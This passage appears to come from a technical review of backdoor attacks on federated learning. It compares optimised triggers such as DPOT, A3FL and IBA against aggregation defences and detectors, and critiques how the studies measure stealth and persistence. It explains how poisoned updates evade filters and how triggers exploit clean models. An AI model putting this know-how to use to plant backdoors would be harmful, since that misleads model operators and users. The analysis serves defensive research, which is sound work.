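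Optimisation made the most difference under FLAME and FLAIR, where a fixed trigger reached 19% and at most 24% respectively. Under the median, a fixed trigger could do almost as well as DPOT if it was large enough, and a 100-pixel trigger reached 99%. Optimisation lets the attacker use a smaller trigger there, as DPOT had only 25 pixels in the main CIFAR-10 tests.

The results under FLAME and FLAIR are also a partial success for the defences. Roughly two in five triggered images did not get the target label, whereas all of them did under the coordinate-wise rules. A backdoor that works about three times in five is still serious for many purposes.

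The Krum results in these experiments are not useful for comparing fixed and optimised triggers, because Krum damaged the model even without an attacker and the fixed trigger already reached 100% attack success against it.

Main-task accuracy under DPOT stayed within two points of its level without an attack.

### Trading a visible trigger for a less visible update

DPOT's success against FLAIR, a strict filter, depended heavily on how many pixels the trigger could cover. Zhang and colleagues tested triggers of different sizes on CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024 pixels.

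| Pixels in the trigger | Share of the image | DPOT's ASR under FLAIR |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 27% |
| 25 | 2.4% | 62% |
| 49 | 4.8% | 89% |
| 100 | 9.8% | 99% |

With 9 pixels, DPOT barely outperformed the best fixed trigger, so optimisation helped very little without a larger trigger. Fixed triggers did not benefit from size in this way and stayed at or below 24% throughout.

A linear model shows why size helps one kind of trigger and not the other. Suppose the model outputs 0.5 on a clean input, a single coordinate of 1, and the attacker wants −1, so the trigger has to lower the output by 1.5. Each pixel the trigger may use has a weight of 0.1, is 0 in the clean image and can take any value between −1 and 1. The best trigger with $k$ pixels sets them all to −1, as long as this does not overshoot. The remaining error is $1.5 - 0.1k$, and the length of the poisoned gradient is

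$$2\,(1.5 - 0.1k)\,\sqrt{1+k}.$$

With 10 pixels the length is 3.3, and with 15 it is zero. An attacker with more than 15 pixels can make each one fainter, and with 25 a value of −0.6 is enough.

If half of the k pixels in a fixed pattern are 1 and half are −1, their effects on the output cancel. The error therefore stays at 1.5 for any k, and the gradient's length is $3\sqrt{1+k}$, which is 9.9 with 10 pixels and 30.1 with 100. The length grows because each added pixel adds a weight whose gradient has the same sign in every poisoned example.

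The same logic applies to a deep network in a weaker form. A larger pixel allowance still permits every smaller trigger, so the lowest possible loss cannot rise as the allowance grows. DPOT's search does not always find that lowest loss, but the measured ASR still rose with each increase in the allowance. The first 16 extra pixels added 35 percentage points and the last 51 added only 10, mostly because the ASR was approaching 100%.

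A large trigger makes the update less conspicuous but is easy to see in the image, even if its pixels are scattered wherever the model is most sensitive. This matters once someone has to present the triggered image to the finished model.

### The number of malicious clients

Zhang and colleagues also raised the share of malicious clients on CIFAR-10, and DPOT's lead over fixed triggers shrank under most aggregation rules. This is partly because fixed triggers left little room for improvement. Under the median, the fixed trigger averaged 98% attack success with 30% of clients malicious, so no trigger could beat it by more than two points. A crude trigger can be enough for an attacker with many clients, so optimisation helps most when the attacker has few. That is also the more realistic case for a system with thousands or millions of participants.

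Against FLAIR, however, DPOT kept its lead as the malicious share grew. This is probably because FLAIR scores each client's behaviour, so adding more clients with the same conspicuous updates mainly gives the server more of them to penalise. The median keeps no record of clients' behaviour, so every malicious value shifts it a little.

### A3FL and IBA on a common benchmark

All these figures for DPOT come from the team that designed it. BackFed, the broadest later comparison of optimised triggers, tests two other attacks. A3FL optimises a small patch against a copy of the model trained to unlearn it, and IBA generates a faint pattern across the whole image. Dao and colleagues ran both attacks in the same way as the unscaled fixed trigger described earlier. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

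| Aggregation rule | A3FL, CIFAR-10 | IBA, CIFAR-10 | Fixed trigger, FEMNIST | A3FL, FEMNIST | IBA, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 96.9 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 97.6 |
| Median | 98.9 | 100.0 | 26.4 | 53.7 | 99.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.6 | 86.2 | 99.9 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Krum | 31.9 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 100.0 |
| Norm clipping | 90.0 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 64.7 | 98.0 |
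| FoolsGold | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 99.8 |
| Robust learning rate | 64.5 | 60.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 73.9 |

On CIFAR-10, six of the eight rules had almost no effect on either attack. The fixed trigger reached 58.2% under plain averaging and 48.9% under norm clipping, and A3FL scored about 40 points higher under each. Dao and colleagues conclude that no robust aggregation rule reliably defends against optimised triggers.

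Optimised triggers also produced backdoors that lasted longer than the fixed trigger's. Dao and colleagues counted the rounds after the attack in which the ASR stayed above 50%, and followed the model for 300 rounds. Under RFA, the fixed trigger's backdoor lasted 70 rounds and A3FL's lasted 297. Under the median, the figures were 6 and 92. Under every rule except the robust learning rate, IBA's ASR was still above 50% when the observation period ended.

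On FEMNIST, however, A3FL was no better than a fixed trigger under most aggregation rules, and slightly worse under plain averaging, RFA, norm clipping and FoolsGold. It had a clear advantage only under the median. Under plain averaging, its backdoor also lasted for less time, 40 rounds compared with 48 for the fixed trigger.

Dao and colleagues attribute this to the small greyscale images, which leave the attacker little to optimise. The trigger sizes are consistent with that explanation. A3FL's patch on FEMNIST was 4 × 4 pixels with one brightness value each, or 16 adjustable numbers. On CIFAR-10 it was 5 × 5 pixels with three colour values each, or 75. IBA can alter every pixel of an image, and it did well on both datasets. DPOT's results by trigger size are also consistent with the explanation. But the experiments on the two datasets also used different networks and different numbers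 of classes and clients, so the size of the search space may not be the whole explanation.

BackFed is a less independent test of IBA than of A3FL, because Khoa Doan and Kok-Seng Wong are authors of both BackFed and IBA. Under Krum, the IBA paper reported 50.3% even for a version that also constrained the weights, whereas BackFed reports 100% for IBA. A pattern that covers the whole image may already fool a converged model to a large extent, in which case it hardly matters whether Krum ever selects a poisoned update.

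### Two partial exceptions

Krum and the robust learning rate both kept A3FL's ASR well below its level under plain averaging on both datasets. Under Krum, the ASR was 31.9% on CIFAR-10 and 3.4% on FEMNIST. Optimisation helped against Krum on CIFAR-10, where the fixed trigger had reached only 5.1%. A3FL's ASR there peaked at 58.0% and stayed above 50% for only three rounds after the attack ended.

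The sampling in BackFed suits Krum reasonably well. With ten clients in a round, Krum's proof covers at most three malicious ones. If the server draws ten clients at random from 100, of whom ten are malicious, it gets more than three malicious clients in fewer than 1% of rounds and none in about a third. Krum resisted A3FL even though the proof's other conditions, such as similar data on all honest clients, did not hold.

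Krum reduced accuracy less here than in the DPOT experiments. When Dao and colleagues trained on FEMNIST from scratch without an attacker, they got 68.2% accuracy with Krum and 74.8% with averaging. The 6.6-point loss is considerable, but the model is still usable.

The robust learning rate resisted both attacks to some degree and stopped A3FL completely on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues suggest that reversing the steps on which clients disagree breaks the link between the target class and the features that the trigger exploits. But with this rule the model reached only 27.9% accuracy on FEMNIST even without an attacker, so the rule's apparent advantage may simply come from making the model hard to teach anything.

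On CIFAR-10, ASR under this rule also varied widely between rounds. The fixed trigger, A3FL and IBA averaged 11.3%, 64.5% and 60.8% over the last 30 rounds, but each reached 100% in at least one round. An operator who stopped training at the wrong moment could therefore release a fully backdoored model. Alternatively, the reversed steps may sometimes have made the model assign the target label to every input, which would also produce an ASR of 100%. Accuracy during the attack would help distinguish these explanations, but Dao and colleagues report accuracy only for training without an attacker.

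With no attacker, FoolsGold reached 10.2% accuracy on FEMNIST and the median reached 54.1%. The attack tests avoided such poor models by starting from weights trained with plain averaging, followed by a warm-up period under the defence. These tests therefore show how a defence performs when an operator adds it to a model that already works. In the DPOT experiments on CIFAR-10, by contrast, attack and defence were both active from the first round.

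### Why two papers disagree about A3FL

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested their attack, A3FL, against twelve defences. Later papers report different success rates for it even without a defence. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, it reached 48.9% in the DPOT paper and 96.9% in BackFed, though the two papers' settings differed in several ways.

| | DPOT experiments | BackFed |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in a round | All 50 | 10 of 100 |
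| Malicious clients in a round | 2 | 1 on average |
| Poisoned share of a malicious client's data | 50% | 31% |
| Model when the attack starts | Untrained | Converged, about 74% accurate |

BackFed's attacker had somewhat more influence. The malicious share of a round multiplied by the poisoned share of the data was 3.1% in BackFed and 2.0% in the DPOT experiments. This difference could explain some of the gap, but probably not a doubling of the ASR.

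Whether the attack starts on a converged model or early in training may matter more. A converged model changes little between rounds, so a trigger fitted to it in one round will still fit in later rounds, and each poisoned update adds to the last. Early in training, the model's features are still forming, and a trigger that exploits them can quickly stop working. DPOT faced the same difficulty in the same experiments and did far better. It also chooses where in the image to put its pixels, whereas A3FL in BackFed optimised the values inside a small patch. If the model is insensitive to the part of the image the patch covers, even the best values may still leave a large error.

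Results may also disagree because of the software. Dao and colleagues found an error in A3FL's official code, which limited poisoned inputs to values between −2 and 2 although valid inputs run from 0 to 1, so the attack could use pixel values that no image can contain. Correcting this made A3FL significantly weaker. They also found that most attacks add the trigger after the program has rescaled the image, whereas a real attacker has to add it before.

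This error alone cannot explain the conflict. If the DPOT experiments used the official code, the error inflated A3FL's result, and a corrected version would have scored below 48.9%. If they used correct code, both papers tested a sound version, and the difference must come from the settings or the tuning. A team that proposes a new attack also has less reason to tune a rival's attack than its own, which can unintentionally lower the baseline's score.

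Qin and colleagues and *SPA* both report about 99% for A3FL without a defence, which favours the higher figure. These results would count as independent support only if neither relied on the faulty code. More generally, the 2026 version of BackFed describes errors in the official code of several attacks that inflated their reported performance, and Dao and colleagues found that several popular methods did worse than advertised when tested under the same conditions.

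A3FL is probably strong against plain averaging when it attacks a converged model, but nobody has shown that it is equally strong against a model in early training. Running the corrected code once from the first round and once from a converged model, with all other settings the same, would test this.

### Whether the updates look honest

In the first version of the DPOT paper, from May 2024, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as stealthy if main-task accuracy stayed within two points of its normal level. They did not measure how similar the poisoned updates were to honest ones, although the paper's title refers to concealing the poisoned updates. Qin and colleagues also measure stealth by the change in main-task accuracy.

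Normal model accuracy doesn't show whether a poisoned update was well hidden, because accuracy also stays normal when a filter catches and discards every poisoned update.

The ASR under a filter is better evidence, but it is indirect because a high value can have several causes. The server may have accepted the poisoned updates because they looked normal, or it may have rejected most of them but accepted enough for the attack to succeed. The trigger may also work on the model with little help from poisoning, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues checked in a separate test.

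A direct test would be to train each malicious client twice from the same global model, once on clean data and once on poisoned data, and compare the two updates in length and direction. The next step would be to check whether the difference exceeds the spread among honest clients in that round, since a filter can only detect a deviation larger than this spread. *FTA* did part of this when it compared the directions of poisoned and honest updates. The full comparison would test DPOT's central claim, that a lower loss makes the poisoned update more similar to a clean one, separately from whether the attack succeeds.

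Optimised triggers may not always hide the update. *Eliminate Distance Differences Induced by Backdoor Attacks* (CVPR 2026) argues that existing attacks with optimised triggers still cause conspicuous differences between backdoored and clean models early in poisoning. It proposes training the backdoor into selected layers and clipping the changes, which requires control over local training. Researchers proposing a new attack have an incentive to find fault with earlier ones, but this criticism is plausible because the gradients should be largest before the global model has learned the trigger.

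BackFed's results under Krum suggest the same for A3FL. If A3FL's poisoned updates resembled honest ones, Krum should select them about as often, but the attack's low ASR suggests that it seldom did. A Multi-Krum server that knew how many malicious updates to expect also correctly identified 84.5% of them on CIFAR-10. Yet A3FL reached an ASR of 98.9% or more under the median, the trimmed mean and RFA. A distinguishable poisoned update can still succeed against those rules if it keeps enough influence after the server combines it with the rest, and an optimised trigger needs less influence to work.

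## How much of the success needs no poisoning

An optimised trigger can make the global model misclassify inputs before any poisoned update reaches the server. An aggregation rule cannot filter out this effect, because no poisoned update causes it. Even if a filter discarded every malicious update, so that only honest clients trained the model, the trigger might still work.

### One pattern that fools most images

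Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that ordinary image classifiers have this weakness. They looked for a single small pattern $v$ that changes the classifier's answer on most images:

$$\lVert v \rVert_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_x\big[f(x+v) \neq f(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $\xi$ limits the size of the pattern, and $1-\delta$ is the minimum share of images on which it must fool the model. The search goes through sample images, and whenever the pattern fails on one, it adds the smallest change that makes the pattern work, then shrinks the pattern back to the permitted size.

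On six unpoisoned networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the patterns changed the answer on 78% to 94% of validation images, depending on the network. They changed no pixel value by more than 10, while an image's largest pixel value averages about 250.

A linear classifier shows why one pattern can work on so many images. Suppose it chooses between two labels by adding up the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every value moves by 0.03 in the direction that favours the wrong label, the score shifts by

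$$3072 \times 0.01 \times 0.03 \approx 0.92 .$$

The shift is the same for every image, except where pixel values are already at their limit, because the weights do not depend on the image. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.017, since most of its effects cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their decision boundaries run in similar directions near different images, so the same change can push many images across a boundary. A 25-pixel trigger is too small to combine thousands of tiny changes, but it can make large ones, which DPOT places where the model is most sensitive.

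Even with 500 images, fewer than one per class, the search found a pattern that fooled one network on more than 30% of the validation images. Clients in the BackFed benchmark hold up to 500 training examples, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a single compromised client probably has enough data for the search.

These fooling rates count any change of label, whereas a backdoor has to produce the target label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set no target, yet most of the altered images received one of a few dominant labels. An attacker who can choose the target could make the task easier by picking one of these labels.

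### Targeted triggers in unpoisoned models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched clean models for patterns that make the model predict a chosen label. In one network they found a patch covering 0.9% of the image that sent 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to a single class. An attacker had used a larger patch, covering 4.6% of the image, to poison another ImageNet model. They call such weaknesses natural backdoors and found 315 in 56 models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model.

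Some natural backdoors use a different pattern for each image. A fixed function that chose the pattern and its position made another network classify every cat as a bird. IBA's trigger generator does something similar. Its patterns vary between images, so they are not universal perturbations in the strict sense, but the generator works across images in the same way.

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme on detecting backdoors, offers tentative evidence for this. In one round of tests on text classifiers, half of the clean models suspected of natural vulnerabilities were trained on the same set of grocery reviews. The programme also found that detectors which reconstruct a trigger from a finished model can recover these natural weaknesses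 and raise a false alarm, so finding a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

### DPOT with every client honest

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of DPOT's success depends on poisoning. In a control experiment, every client trained on clean data while the attacker still optimised triggers against the global model. The table compares the ASR in this experiment, the trigger-only success, with the ASR of the full attack, both in per cent. The last column gives the gain from poisoning as a share of the images on which the trigger alone failed.

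| Dataset and rule | ASR measured | No poisoned updates | Full attack | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain average | End of training | 55.6 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, FLAIR | Average over rounds | 45.9 | 50.7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, FLAME | Average over rounds | 51.0 | 56.1 | 10 |
| FEMNIST, FLAME | Average over rounds | 35.7 | 86.1 | 78 |

Under plain averaging, the trigger alone worked on more than half of the images, and poisoning made it work on the rest. Under FLAIR and FLAME on CIFAR-10, poisoning added only about five percentage points to the ASR. Even if FLAME had rejected every poisoned update, the ASR would still have averaged about 51%. No filter can reduce it further, because that takes a defence that makes the model less sensitive to such patterns.

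The averages may understate the effect of poisoning by the end of training, because they include early rounds before the backdoor had much time to build up. DPOT's final ASR on CIFAR-10 was a few points above its average under FLAME and about 12 points above under FLAIR. Some of that difference could come from poisoning, but the trigger alone may also have worked better on the later models.

Zhang and colleagues nonetheless hold that concealing the poisoned updates plays "a critical role" in the attack. The control experiment gives this claim only limited support. Plain averaging has no filter, so the 44-point gain there shows only that poisoning strengthens the trigger. Concealment should matter most with FLAIR and FLAME, which do filter updates, but on CIFAR-10 the gain nearly disappeared. Either the filters kept out most of the poisoned updates, or the updates got in and changed little,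 which is possible because a trigger that already works leaves the model little to learn.

The 50-point gain on FEMNIST is good evidence that effective poisoned updates got past FLAME. But in the scaling tests on the same dataset, a fixed trigger also reached a high ASR under FLAME when the attacker did not scale its updates, so getting past FLAME on FEMNIST evidently did not require an optimised trigger.

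A fair test of concealment would compare how much ASR each kind of trigger gains from its poisoned updates. On CIFAR-10 under FLAME, the fixed trigger had a final ASR of 19%. An arbitrary patch rarely makes an unpoisoned model predict the target label, so much of that 19% probably came from poisoning. The fixed trigger may therefore have gained as much from its updates as DPOT did, and DPOT's large lead in ASR would then come mostly from how well its optimised trigger already worked on an unpoisoned model.

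Zhang and colleagues also remark that DPOT's trigger can work even when the poisoning fails. This helps an attacker, but it is the advantage of an evasion attack, which alters only a model's inputs, not its training.

### Caught updates and successful attacks in BackFed

Dao and colleagues saw the same effect in BackFed. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was as high as 60% before the attacker began to poison the model. They conclude that the triggers act as universal adversarial perturbations. They are discussing optimised triggers in general, with IBA as the example, so the 60% figure may not apply to A3FL.

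Their tests of detectors show more clearly that success and stealth do not always go together. They tested Multi-Krum and BackdoorIndicator, the defence that plants its own test task. The table gives the share of malicious updates that each detector caught on CIFAR-10 and the resulting ASR, in per cent.

| Attack | Caught by Multi-Krum | ASR | Caught by BackdoorIndicator | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
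| Fixed trigger | 83.0 | 12.2 | 66.6 | 81.6 |
| A3FL | 84.5 | 60.5 | 93.5 | 17.2 |
| IBA | 81.8 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 |

Multi-Krum was given the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know, and discarded exactly that many updates. Its precision (the share of discarded updates that were malicious) therefore equals the share of malicious updates that it discarded. Discarding the same number at random would have removed fewer than one in five of the malicious updates.

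Each of the three attacks submitted about one malicious update per round for 300 rounds. Multi-Krum accepted roughly 50 of these updates in each attack, yet the attack success rate ranged from 12.2% to 100%. Better concealment cannot explain the difference, because Multi-Krum rejected updates from the optimised attacks about as often as those from the fixed-trigger attack. Either the optimised triggers worked without much poisoning, or each accepted update raised their success rate more.

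The rise in IBA's success rate from 60% or less to 100% probably comes more from further training of its trigger generator than from poisoning. BackdoorIndicator caught all but about two of the 300 or so poisoned updates, and the attack still succeeded on every image. Confirming the explanation would require a run without any malicious updates.

A3FL seems to depend much more on its poisoned updates. Its ASR was 17.2% when about 20 of them got through, 60.5% with about 46, and 96.9% under plain averaging, which accepts them all. The comparison is rough because each defence also produces a somewhat different model, and the trigger alone may work better on some models than on others.

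Dao and colleagues' table shows that Multi-Krum identified more than 80% of the malicious updates from both A3FL and IBA, and that BackdoorIndicator held A3FL to 17.2%. These results contradict their summary, which says that both attacks defeat every detector and reduce detection to near-random or ineffective levels.

BackdoorIndicator is an exception to the summary, but it flags too many honest updates to be a practical solution. In the A3FL test on CIFAR-10, it flagged almost seven honest updates for every malicious one. On FEMNIST, it flagged 99.1% of the updates in rounds with no attacker, and accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. Its success against A3FL may also depend on the set-up, since A3FL reached 53.9% against the same defence in the experiments of *SPA*.

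On FEMNIST, optimised triggers helped malicious updates get past Multi-Krum, which caught 26.3% of them with the fixed trigger, 13.9% with A3FL and 0.2% with IBA. Random choice would have caught 10% to 13%, so A3FL's updates looked about as ordinary as honest ones, and IBA's looked more ordinary than most. A possible reason is that Multi-Krum compares distances between updates, and honest updates may vary widely on FEMNIST.

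A3FL gained little from this concealment, since it was rarely more successful than a fixed trigger on FEMNIST. It also hid its updates from only some detectors. DeepSight, which looks for signs that a client trained on unusually uniform data, caught 93.7% of them, the same share as with the fixed trigger.

### What poisoning adds

Even if a trigger already fools an unpoisoned model half the time, poisoning can still make it stronger, more reliable and longer-lasting.

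There is good evidence that poisoning strengthens the attack. Besides DPOT's rise from 55.6% to 100%, a direct comparison comes from ordinary, centralised training. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) tested the same kind of optimised trigger on a classifier trained on clean data and on one trained with 1% of the data poisoned. The attacker computed the triggers on a substitute network instead of the victim's own model. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

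| Substitute network | Clean classifier | Poisoned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.9 | 81.6 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.8 | 84.1 |
| PreResNet18 | 75.5 | 96.5 |
| ResNet18 | 61.4 | 96.8 |

Poisoning added 34 points to the attack's success on average. It also made the attack more reliable, since success varied by 35 points across substitute networks on the clean classifier but by 15 on the poisoned one. On the clean classifier, the trigger worked best when the attacker's network was a PreResNet18, like the victim, and poisoning helped most when the designs differed. The size of the gain may not carry over to federated learning, because these triggers differ from image to image and no server filters the training.

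Poisoning may not account for all of the 1,000 rounds that the backdoor in *SPA* lasted. The backdoor started from a weakness of the clean global model, which might have persisted for some of that time anyway. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested their patterns on networks that had not been used to compute them, and the patterns still changed the answer on 39% to 74% of images. Those networks differed in both design and weights, whereas honest federated training changes only the weights, so an old trigger could plausibly survive many rounds of it without any backdoor. However, reaching a chosen label is a stricter test than changing the answer, and a small patch may transfer less well than a pattern across the whole image.

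EDBA, the attack with which Wang and colleagues try to separate the backdoor from the main task, searches for the image trigger that changes the model's outputs as much as possible:

$$\max_{\varphi}\; \sum_x d\big(f_w(\varphi(x)),\, f_w(x)\big),$$

where $f_w$ gives the class scores and $d$ measures how far their directions differ. This objective does not mention the target label, so the malicious client has to teach the model that link by training on poisoned data. The search is still close to the one for a universal adversarial perturbation, since both look for a pattern that changes the current model's answers on many images. If the changed answers happen to fall mostly under the target label, EDBA could have considerable trigger-only success too. Its design makes this less likely than for DPOT, but only a measurement on an unpoisoned model can settle it.

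### Controls that separate the trigger from the backdoor

A study of an optimised trigger needs to measure trigger-only success under every aggregation rule it tests, because the rule affects the model even when all clients are honest. The control run should use the same data, client selection and starting weights as the attack, and give the attacker the same number of search steps. The attacker also has to optimise the trigger afresh on the unpoisoned model, because a trigger taken from the poisoned run would be fitted to a different model and make poisoning look more important than it was.

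Experimenters also need to record how often the server accepts malicious updates and compare this with the rate for honest ones. Lian and colleagues did so for whole and split fixed triggers. For rules that give updates different weights, such as the geometric median, the equivalent is the total weight that malicious updates receive. The median and the trimmed mean accept or reject single coordinates, so experimenters can instead compare the round's result with and without the malicious updates.

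To measure persistence, the experimenter should freeze the trigger when the last poisoned update arrives. An attacker who keeps renewing it can exploit each new model, and the ASR may then stay high after the backdoor has gone. The frozen trigger also needs a control, which is a trigger optimised on the unpoisoned model and frozen in the same round $T$. If $\varphi_T$ and $\varphi'_T$ are the two triggers, and $w_t$ and $w'_t$ the poisoned and unpoisoned models in a later round $t$, the lasting contribution of poisoning is

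$$\text{ASR}(w_t,\, \varphi_T) \;-\; \text{ASR}(w'_t,\, \varphi'_T) .$$

Suppose the frozen trigger works on 70% of images 500 rounds after the attack, while the control trigger works on 50% against the unpoisoned model. Poisoning then accounts for 20 percentage points, although persistence as usually defined would include all 70. If both figures were 50%, the attacker would have gained nothing lasting from compromising the clients.

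## What the attacker needs outside the benchmark

Compromising clients takes money and effort, which benchmarks leave out. The researcher declares some clients malicious, lets them read the global model and freely share each new trigger, and adds the trigger directly to image files. An attacker on a deployed system has to obtain all of these capabilities.

### How many clients an attacker could control

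*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) puts the realistic limit for systems with thousands of clients or more at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning. For model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device, the limit is 0.01%. These figures come from surveys and discussions with practitioners, not from counts of compromised devices. Attack papers at the time assumed up to 25%, which would mean 250 million phones for Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations.

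Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000. At the $25 per device that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume, the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million. The attacker might also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone with that much access could make money more directly through stolen passwords or bank fraud.

The percentages suit very large systems best. If the operator lets them all join, 100 cheap phones costing $2,500 in total make up 1% of a system with 10,000 clients.

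A newer proposal, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), allows the attacker far more clients. Chen, Zhao and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to control 1% to 10% of clients, with clients sampled at random and no scaling of updates. They cite two earlier attack papers for this range, including the one that introduced A3FL, so it reflects research practice more than evidence about compromised devices.

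The table shows what these rates mean for a single round. The last two rows assume 1,000 clients per round, which is at the high end for a real deployment.

| Setting | Compromised clients | Clients per round | Malicious per round, on average | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackFed | 10% | 10 | 1 | 67% |
| Chen and colleagues, lowest rate | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Data poisoning, 2021 limit | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
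| Model poisoning, 2021 limit | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

A data poisoner at the 2021 limit gets about as many malicious updates into each round as the attacker in BackFed. But each is one of 1,000 updates instead of one of ten, so it contributes a hundredth as much to a plain average. Scaling the update by 100 would make up the difference but would also make it conspicuous.

In the word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, attackers who scaled their updates needed to control 0.01% of participants to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, which equals the limit for model poisoning. Attackers who only poisoned data needed 0.5%, five times the 2021 limit of 0.1% for data poisoning. Neither attack used an optimised trigger, which should need fewer poisoned updates. DOPA, which does optimise its trigger, succeeded with one client in 100, but that is still ten times the data-poisoning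 limit.

The low limits do not apply to a small consortium of hospitals or banks, where every member usually takes part in every round. One compromised member out of 20 is 5% of the clients, the same share as in the DPOT experiments. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They also found data poisoning completely ineffective in such consortia, but they tested only attacks that lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack has a narrower aim, so it could succeed where those attacks fail.

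### Random sampling and unreliable clients

Many attack papers place malicious clients in every round, or in a run of consecutive rounds. Chen and colleagues point out that if the server picks each client with 10% probability, a particular client has only a 0.001% chance of taking part in five given consecutive rounds. This overstates the difficulty for an attacker who controls several clients. An attacker with 10 of 100 clients has at least one client in each of the five rounds about 13% of the time.

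Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks, including A3FL and CerP, under plain averaging. Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many datasets. The harsher conditions included random sampling, uneven data, clients that trained for different lengths of time and clients that dropped out. Results then varied widely between datasets and often between rounds, and adding malicious clients did not always help. Several attacks still did well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. The clearest failures were on tables of hospital and shopping records, and the attacks that Chen and colleagues name there used no optimised trigger. Their results therefore cast more doubt on older attacks than on A3FL.

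In their survey of 14 federated learning platforms, 11 listed no defence against poisoning, and the other three offered Krum or Bulyan. An operator can add a defence that the platform lacks, but many deployed systems probably use plain averaging. An attacker on such a system has no filter to evade, so an optimised trigger is useful only because it makes the backdoor stronger or longer-lasting.

### Reading the model and sharing the trigger

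Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out the kind of attacker that DPOT assumes. In their view, someone who can only alter a phone's data cannot see the current global model, and so cannot adapt the data to it. Someone who can read the model has already broken into the phone and would choose model poisoning, which is more powerful. DPOT's trusted hardware prevents the attacker from altering the training program, which resolves the second objection. The first objection remains, because the attacker still has to get the weights out of the device. Poisoning only the data may therefore take as much effort per client as model poisoning.

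An attacker needs only one compromised client to read the model in a round when the server selects that client. Planting a backdoor takes more clients, and they have to agree on a trigger. In A3FL, as Dao and colleagues describe it, one client computes the trigger from its own data and passes it to the others. IBA's attackers share a trigger generator in the same way. Sharing adds communication, and searching for the trigger takes time. IBA's clients must train the generator until it reaches a set success rate, which could delay their updates. Chen and colleagues note that rounds have a fixed length and the server leaves out clients that are too slow.

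*XFED (2026)* argues that compromised devices, such as those infected by silent malware, are more likely to act independently than to coordinate in every round. Its attack manipulates updates directly, so it does not test whether independent clients can build a common backdoor. If each client fits a trigger to its own data, the triggers may differ, and training the model on one may do little to make another work.

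The attacker's final trigger also has to work on the model that users receive. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, the attacker sees the model about once every ten rounds with 1,000 clients per round, and about once every hundred rounds with 100, so its last view may be well out of date when training ends. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that the model a phone uses is separate from the one it is helping to train, so querying the app does not reveal how training is progressing.

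How useful a lasting backdoor is depends on where the finished model runs. If it runs on users' phones, an attacker who can read it there can fit a new trigger to it, which is an evasion attack and needs no poisoning. If the operator keeps the model on its own servers, the attacker has to rely on the trigger used during training, so a lasting backdoor is much more useful.

### Attacking only now and then

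An attacker whose clients are rarely selected can only attack intermittently. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) compared intermittent and continuous attacks on a system that detects crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One of the four agencies training the detector was malicious. It held 38% of the clients' videos and relabelled its low-light footage of incidents as normal so that the detector would miss incidents in the dark. The trigger was fixed, but the attacker edited its updates, keeping only the changes to the weights that training had altered least and multiplying those changes by 1.5.

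The server used either plain averaging or FedProx, which discourages clients from moving far from the global model but does not filter updates. Backdoor accuracy is the share of low-light incidents that the detector classified as normal. The table gives averages over five limits on how many weights the attacker could change.

| Attack and rule | Peak backdoor accuracy (%) | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | Rounds until it stayed below 25% | Total rounds at 25% or more |
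|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent, plain average | 56.7 | 1.7 | 120 | 336 |
| Continuous, plain average | 77.1 | 7.5 | 82 | 301 |
| Intermittent, FedProx | 54.2 | 1.0 | 119 | 308 |
| Continuous, FedProx | 72.6 | 4.2 | 136 | 316 |

The last two columns count rounds after the attack ended. They seem to conflict, since a backdoor whose accuracy stays below 25% after 120 rounds cannot exceed 25% in 336 rounds. Presumably the first measure smooths accuracy over several rounds, while the second counts each round separately. Backdoor accuracy typically fluctuated by about six points, so individual rounds could exceed 25% after the smoothed value had fallen below it.

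Kaur and colleagues conclude that intermittent attacks are more worrying than continuous ones because they barely disturb clean accuracy and last longer. The evidence on accuracy is good, but the evidence on persistence is weak. Under FedProx, the continuous attack lasted longer. Under plain averaging, the intermittent attack's lead comes from the setting in which the attacker could change the fewest weights, where it lasted 250 rounds and the continuous attack lasted 53. In the other four settings, the two attacks averaged 88 and 89 rounds.

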